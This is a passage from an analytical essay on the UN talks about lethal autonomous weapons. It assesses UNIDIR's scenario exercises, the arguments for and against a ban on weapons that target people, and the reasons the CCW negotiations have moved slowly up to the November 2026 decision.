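The main argument for using scenarios is that phrases such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" mean little without a context. In UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), Puscas writes that the multilateral talks remain very abstract and that less effort has gone into working out how IHL applies in practice. If several governments work through the same scenario, they can see where their interpretations differ without disclosing sensitive information, because the states, places and war are fictional and the scenarios do not specify a particular weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that officials in international meetings should also make clear whether they are giving a national position, discussing a hypothetical case or thinking aloud. That would address the difficulty Goussac and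 Pacholska had in comparing public statements, if officials also say which of their safeguards they consider legally binding.

Ready-made scenarios may help smaller governments most. Many states still have no national position on LAWS, and few could afford to assemble such a range of experts themselves. Afina reports that participants in all four regional meetings valued the scenario exercises, and that diplomats particularly appreciated hearing from military officers. But Afina does not report that participants' legal views moved closer together.

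Secrecy also limits what states can learn from one another. The answers for Land-105 depended heavily on Alpha's orders and on what the weapon's sensors could tell apart, and governments often keep both secret. When two states disagree about a scenario, they may be reading the law differently or just imagining different weapons. The method should work best on questions that depend little on such details, such as whether carrying a rifle can ever be enough to make someone a target.

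### Restating the law or adding a ban

Human Rights Watch wants more than clearer interpretation of existing law. In its January 2026 statement on the rolling text, it objected that the first five paragraphs of the part on prohibitions and regulations largely repeat existing IHL. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had described that part as containing obligations specific to LAWS, and the part before it as containing existing law. If Human Rights Watch is right, the draft's prohibitions add little to states' existing obligations.

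Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing legal and ethical risks, including algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. Acheson records that other participants in the chair's online consultation with observers that month wanted the same ban. The ICRC also supports it.

Such a ban would end the Land-105 exercise at the fourth step, because all three of its options for using LAWS target Beta's ground forces. The ban would rule them out however well the weapon distinguished soldiers from farmers. Commanders would have a much simpler rule and would not have to notice in time that conditions had become adverse. The objection based on dignity would apply even if the sensor were perfect, because it concerns whether a machine should select a human being to kill at all.

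Those who think existing law is sufficient reply, according to Afina, that nobody can call LAWS unlawful by nature without knowing where and how a force will use them. A ban on targeting people would rule out an attack on soldiers in an isolated trench as well as one on a crowded road. It would also need a clear definition of targeting people. Participants in Afina's consultations noted the ambiguity when a weapon targets an object but kills the people in it, as with a tank and its crew.

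Afina also describes a middle group, which wants a binding instrument that reaffirms existing prohibitions but believes that some LAWS could help armed forces comply with IHL. Such a treaty could confirm that the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering cover the new technology, and states that disagree about the details could still sign it. But it would not give a soldier in Land-105 the protection that Human Rights Watch wants, because an enemy soldier who is still fighting is a lawful target under existing law.

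### Does the compendium favour the status quo?

A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026 described specific binding international standards for LAWS as virtually non-existent. A tool that examines only existing law could make this lack of standards look more workable than it is. The scenario questions concern how a LAWS could comply with IHL, not whether IHL should change, and the exercise ends with safeguards and technical requirements. Facilitators should also steer participants away from "general political debate about autonomous weapons". A strict facilitator could treat the case for a ban as part of that debate and return the discussion to the convoy scenario.

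Persi Paoli and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They write that the analysis requires them to include uses of LAWS, but that the scenarios do not assume such uses are necessary, feasible or lawful. They say that their focus on IHL does not deny the importance of other law, such as human rights law. Facilitators must not push any interpretation or regulatory outcome, and must record differing views accurately. Participants are also meant to ask whether a LAWS would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon. They could conclude that it would not, and reaching that conclusion across many scenarios would support a prohibition.

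These replies answer the charge that the compendium promotes LAWS, but they do not fully answer the charge about the status quo. The authors want states to agree on prohibitions and regulations, so they are not defending inaction. But case-by-case analysis naturally produces conditions for using a weapon, and people who have spent a morning refining those conditions may be less inclined to ask whether the weapon should exist. The rule against political debate is sensible, since delegates have the formal sessions for that, but it strengthens this tendency.

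The remedy would be simple, because the authors allow users to change any part of a scenario. A group could run Land-105 once under existing law and once under a rule that no LAWS may target people, then compare what Alpha would lose under the ban with the mistakes the ban would prevent. Supporters and opponents would both have to be specific about the drawbacks of their positions. The comparison could not settle the objection based on dignity, but it would let the group discuss the proposed ban without turning the session into a general debate.

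There is little evidence so far of how governments use the compendium. UNODA gives no attendance figures or findings for UNIDIR's four workshops at the GGE's last session. In July, UNIDIR announced briefings, training, workshops in individual countries and a digital version that users could customise. There is no public record of a government changing a policy, a weapon review or a negotiating position because of the scenarios. Some may have used them privately, as the design encourages, but the promised comparison between states requires at least a few to publish their answers to the same scenario.

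## Why have the talks been slow?

Governments first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend another two years developing rules. UNIDIR's researchers stress the questions that states have not yet resolved. Critics blame the CCW's procedures or the governments that do not want binding rules.

### From the first meeting to the 2026 decision

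Michael Moeller, head of the UN's Conference on Disarmament, urged delegates at the first meeting to take bold action, according to The Express Tribune's *UN talks take aim at 'killer robots'* (2014). The ICRC's Kathleen Lawand said the central issue was the possible loss of human control over identifying and attacking targets, and this is still the central issue.

The GGE first met in November 2017, after an 18-month gap in the talks. *The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Governmental Meeting* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the group's more formal format might look like progress while diplomacy fell far behind the technology. In 2019 states agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles.

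Supporters of a treaty hoped that the CCW's review conference in December 2021 would open negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for an ambitious plan, but the conference ended without one. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty, according to sources in Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The United States had earlier argued that autonomous weapons could be more precise.

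After the new mandate of 2023, the chair's rolling text gave delegations something concrete to support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and were ready to start. That was about a third of the convention's parties. A year later the number had reached 76, including a majority of the parties (70 of 128), according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

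The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The report recommended that the next review conference endorse the agreed elements and decide, also by consensus, how the work should continue. Reaching agreement required concessions, and Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on late changes. The final text dropped ethical considerations and references to the design and development of weapons, as well as to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covered only IHL instead of all international law.

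The review conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Its Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, said the parties had agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express). Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules within a short time, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The decision left open whether the rules will be binding, and one diplomat from a country that wants new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

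### The case that states need to know more

Persi Paoli has made no known public remark on why the talks have been slow. At the UN consultations on these weapons in New York in May 2025, his colleagues Ioana Puscas and Shimona Mohan spoke for UNIDIR. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) does not list him among the speakers.

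Persi Paoli comes closest to explaining the slow pace in the compendium he co-wrote. He and his colleagues argue that to put the two-tier approach into practice, states must close gaps in their knowledge and bring more governments into the work. Many states lack a national position or the capacity to take part in multilateral talks, so the debate draws on fewer and less varied views. The old disagreements over IHL and the abstractness of the talks, which UNIDIR pointed out again in July 2026, add to the difficulty. Persi Paoli and his colleagues do not claim that better knowledge would already have produced a treaty.

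The United States made a similar case for more work at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the machine-generated UN transcript. Its delegate said the GGE had run out of time, particularly on how existing IHL rules apply to the use of LAWS and when states should review a modified weapon. The delegate asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, smaller groups for legal and technical problems, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Singapore also saw value in more detailed expert work and warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out.

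France also saw unresolved issues, including testing, accountability in practice and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, but it was willing to work on them under a mandate to negotiate. New Zealand thought negotiators could deal with the points the GGE had failed to agree on, and Mexico argued that the remaining disagreements showed states had identified the issues clearly enough. Open technical questions are therefore a reason for expert work, but they do not explain why negotiations cannot begin at the same time.

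The growth in support also raises doubts about the explanation that the talks are slow because states lack national positions. In a year, 34 more states declared themselves ready to negotiate, yet the conference still avoided the word "negotiate". UNIDIR may well be right about the gaps in national positions, since joining such a declaration takes much less expertise than deciding how a weapon should recognise a surrendering soldier. But the leading opponents of binding rules are major arms-producing states with plenty of military lawyers and engineers. Training diplomats from smaller countries could improve the debate without changing those governments' minds.

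### The forum and its rules

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued that countries should find another forum, since almost ten years of CCW meetings had not produced even voluntary commitments on these weapons. It attributed this failure to the consensus rule, a lack of common purpose and deadlines, and threats to inclusivity. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also lists objections to the consensus rule among the most prominent criticisms of the GGE.

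Events in 2026 support much of this case. Seventy parties were in favour of negotiations, so a simple majority vote in November might well have opened them. But the consensus rule did not prevent an agreement in September, which in den Bosch called monumental. The rule had more effect on the agreement's content. Brazil's delegate noted that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version of the rolling text. Austria's delegate complained that, after three years of drafting, a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

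The criticism about deadlines is only partly right, because the GGE had one. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch reminded delegates on 31 August that they had the room for only 30 more hours, and they finished their work. But a deadline puts the most pressure on those who most want a result. A government that is content with existing law loses little if time runs out, so it can demand deletions and wait. In November diplomats again spent hours overnight arguing over a handful of words. A deadline would probably help supporters of a treaty more if they could go ahead without every government's agreement.

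Meeting time was also short, at ten formal days a year plus informal consultations. The United States wanted more sessions. Panama doubted the value of repeating the same discussions and proposed at most five days of meetings if the new mandate resembled the old one. Whether more time would speed up the talks depends on whether delegates are there to negotiate, and they disagreed about that in September. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, while Brazil said that merely continuing to deliberate was unacceptable. The word "elaborate" is vague enough to fit both positions, so the argument over the group's purpose may resume at the next session.

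Human Rights Watch's concern about inclusivity proved well founded. In August, Russia had accepted the arrangements for non-governmental participants for that session only, and its delegate insisted that they set no precedent. The issue came back in November, when a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the start of the review conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The News International reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. The conference therefore lost negotiating time for a reason unrelated to how much delegates knew about the weapons.

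It is less clear that another forum would do better. In den Bosch values the CCW because states with different security outlooks, technologies and legal approaches deal directly with one another there. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the work elsewhere, since competing processes could deepen the divisions. Russia also favoured the CCW, calling it the best possible platform, but Russia sees no need for new rules and so has an obvious reason to prefer a forum where it has a veto.

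A group of willing states could write a treaty faster and make it stricter, but its members may leave if a powerful neighbour stays out. Russia never joined the landmine ban, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because of Russian threats, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes. After the November decision, some observers and former military officials still thought states should be prepared to consider a process outside the current framework.

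### Rivalry and national interest

The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* identifies geopolitical tension and mistrust as the most important obstacle, ahead of substantive disagreement and the CCW's working methods, and calls for strong political leadership. The fighting in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East gives campaigners a reason to hurry, but it also gives armed forces a reason to keep their options open.

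Yet the September report passed despite this rivalry, with Russia and the United States both accepting a common description of LAWS and a text on human control. Rivalry probably explains why they resist binding limits better than it explains why the talks stall or advance in a particular month. Leadership also mattered. Several delegations credited the chair, in den Bosch, with getting the report through, though even a skilled chair cannot give a government a reason to want a treaty.

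Russia and the United States resist new law, saying existing law is sufficient. Russia's delegate also said in September that LAWS have big advantages and could reduce harm in war, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. A government that believes this has little reason to hurry. Campaigners suspect that some states are protecting their investment in these weapons. After the 2021 failure, Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots said the outcome would please the militarised states that were making such investments. Commercial or military interest may well play a part, but a government's opposition to a treaty does not prove which reason matters most.

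Delay is a problem whichever of these explanations is right. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that in den Bosch warned in March 2026 that technology could overtake the talks. AI systems that help people choose targets are already an example, at the edge of the GGE's subject. SIPRI points out that the rolling text's description of an autonomous weapon does not cover these systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Some participants think they raise similar concerns to autonomous weapons. A treaty based on the present description could therefore be too narrow from the start, even if states finish it on time.

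### Telling a lack of knowledge from a lack of will

A government that needs more information and one that wants to avoid a treaty can both ask for more time. The difference should appear once someone answers their questions. The American question about modified weapons would be a good test. The parties could ask a small group of lawyers and engineers to decide, by a fixed date, which changes to a weapon's software require a new legal review. If the United States then accepted a rule based on the answer, it probably did need more information. If it agreed with the experts but refused to turn their answer into an obligation, or moved on to a new objection, a lack of will would better explain its hesitation.

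The September deletions are weaker evidence of the same kind. The words on predictability and traceability had been in the draft since 2024, so delegations had time to study them. A state that found them technically unclear could have proposed a definition, so deleting them suggests that it did not want the duty. But in den Bosch says the final report still requires that people can understand how a LAWS will be used and what effects to expect, and some delegations may have preferred that simpler test.

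Over the next two years, the advanced military powers could help fill the gaps that UNIDIR describes by giving detailed accounts of how they test and review weapons. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states meet their IHL obligations, and India wanted a place to compare how countries put the agreed elements into practice. If these governments offer only general assurances, their requests for more expert work will be less convincing, although military secrecy would explain some of what they withhold.

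Greater participation by smaller states would help show whether their lack of capacity has slowed the talks. Ten delegates attended the GGE's last session through a sponsorship programme, and in den Bosch hoped that they would consider bringing their countries into the convention. If sponsorship and UNIDIR's training lead more governments to table their own proposals, and those proposals resolve disputed points, a lack of capacity was holding the work back. If participation grows and the same few governments still refuse binding rules, capacity was not the main obstacle. The rise in support between 2025 and 2026 already suggests the latter, as does Russia's statement in September, after 12 years of talks, that its position on regulation had not changed.
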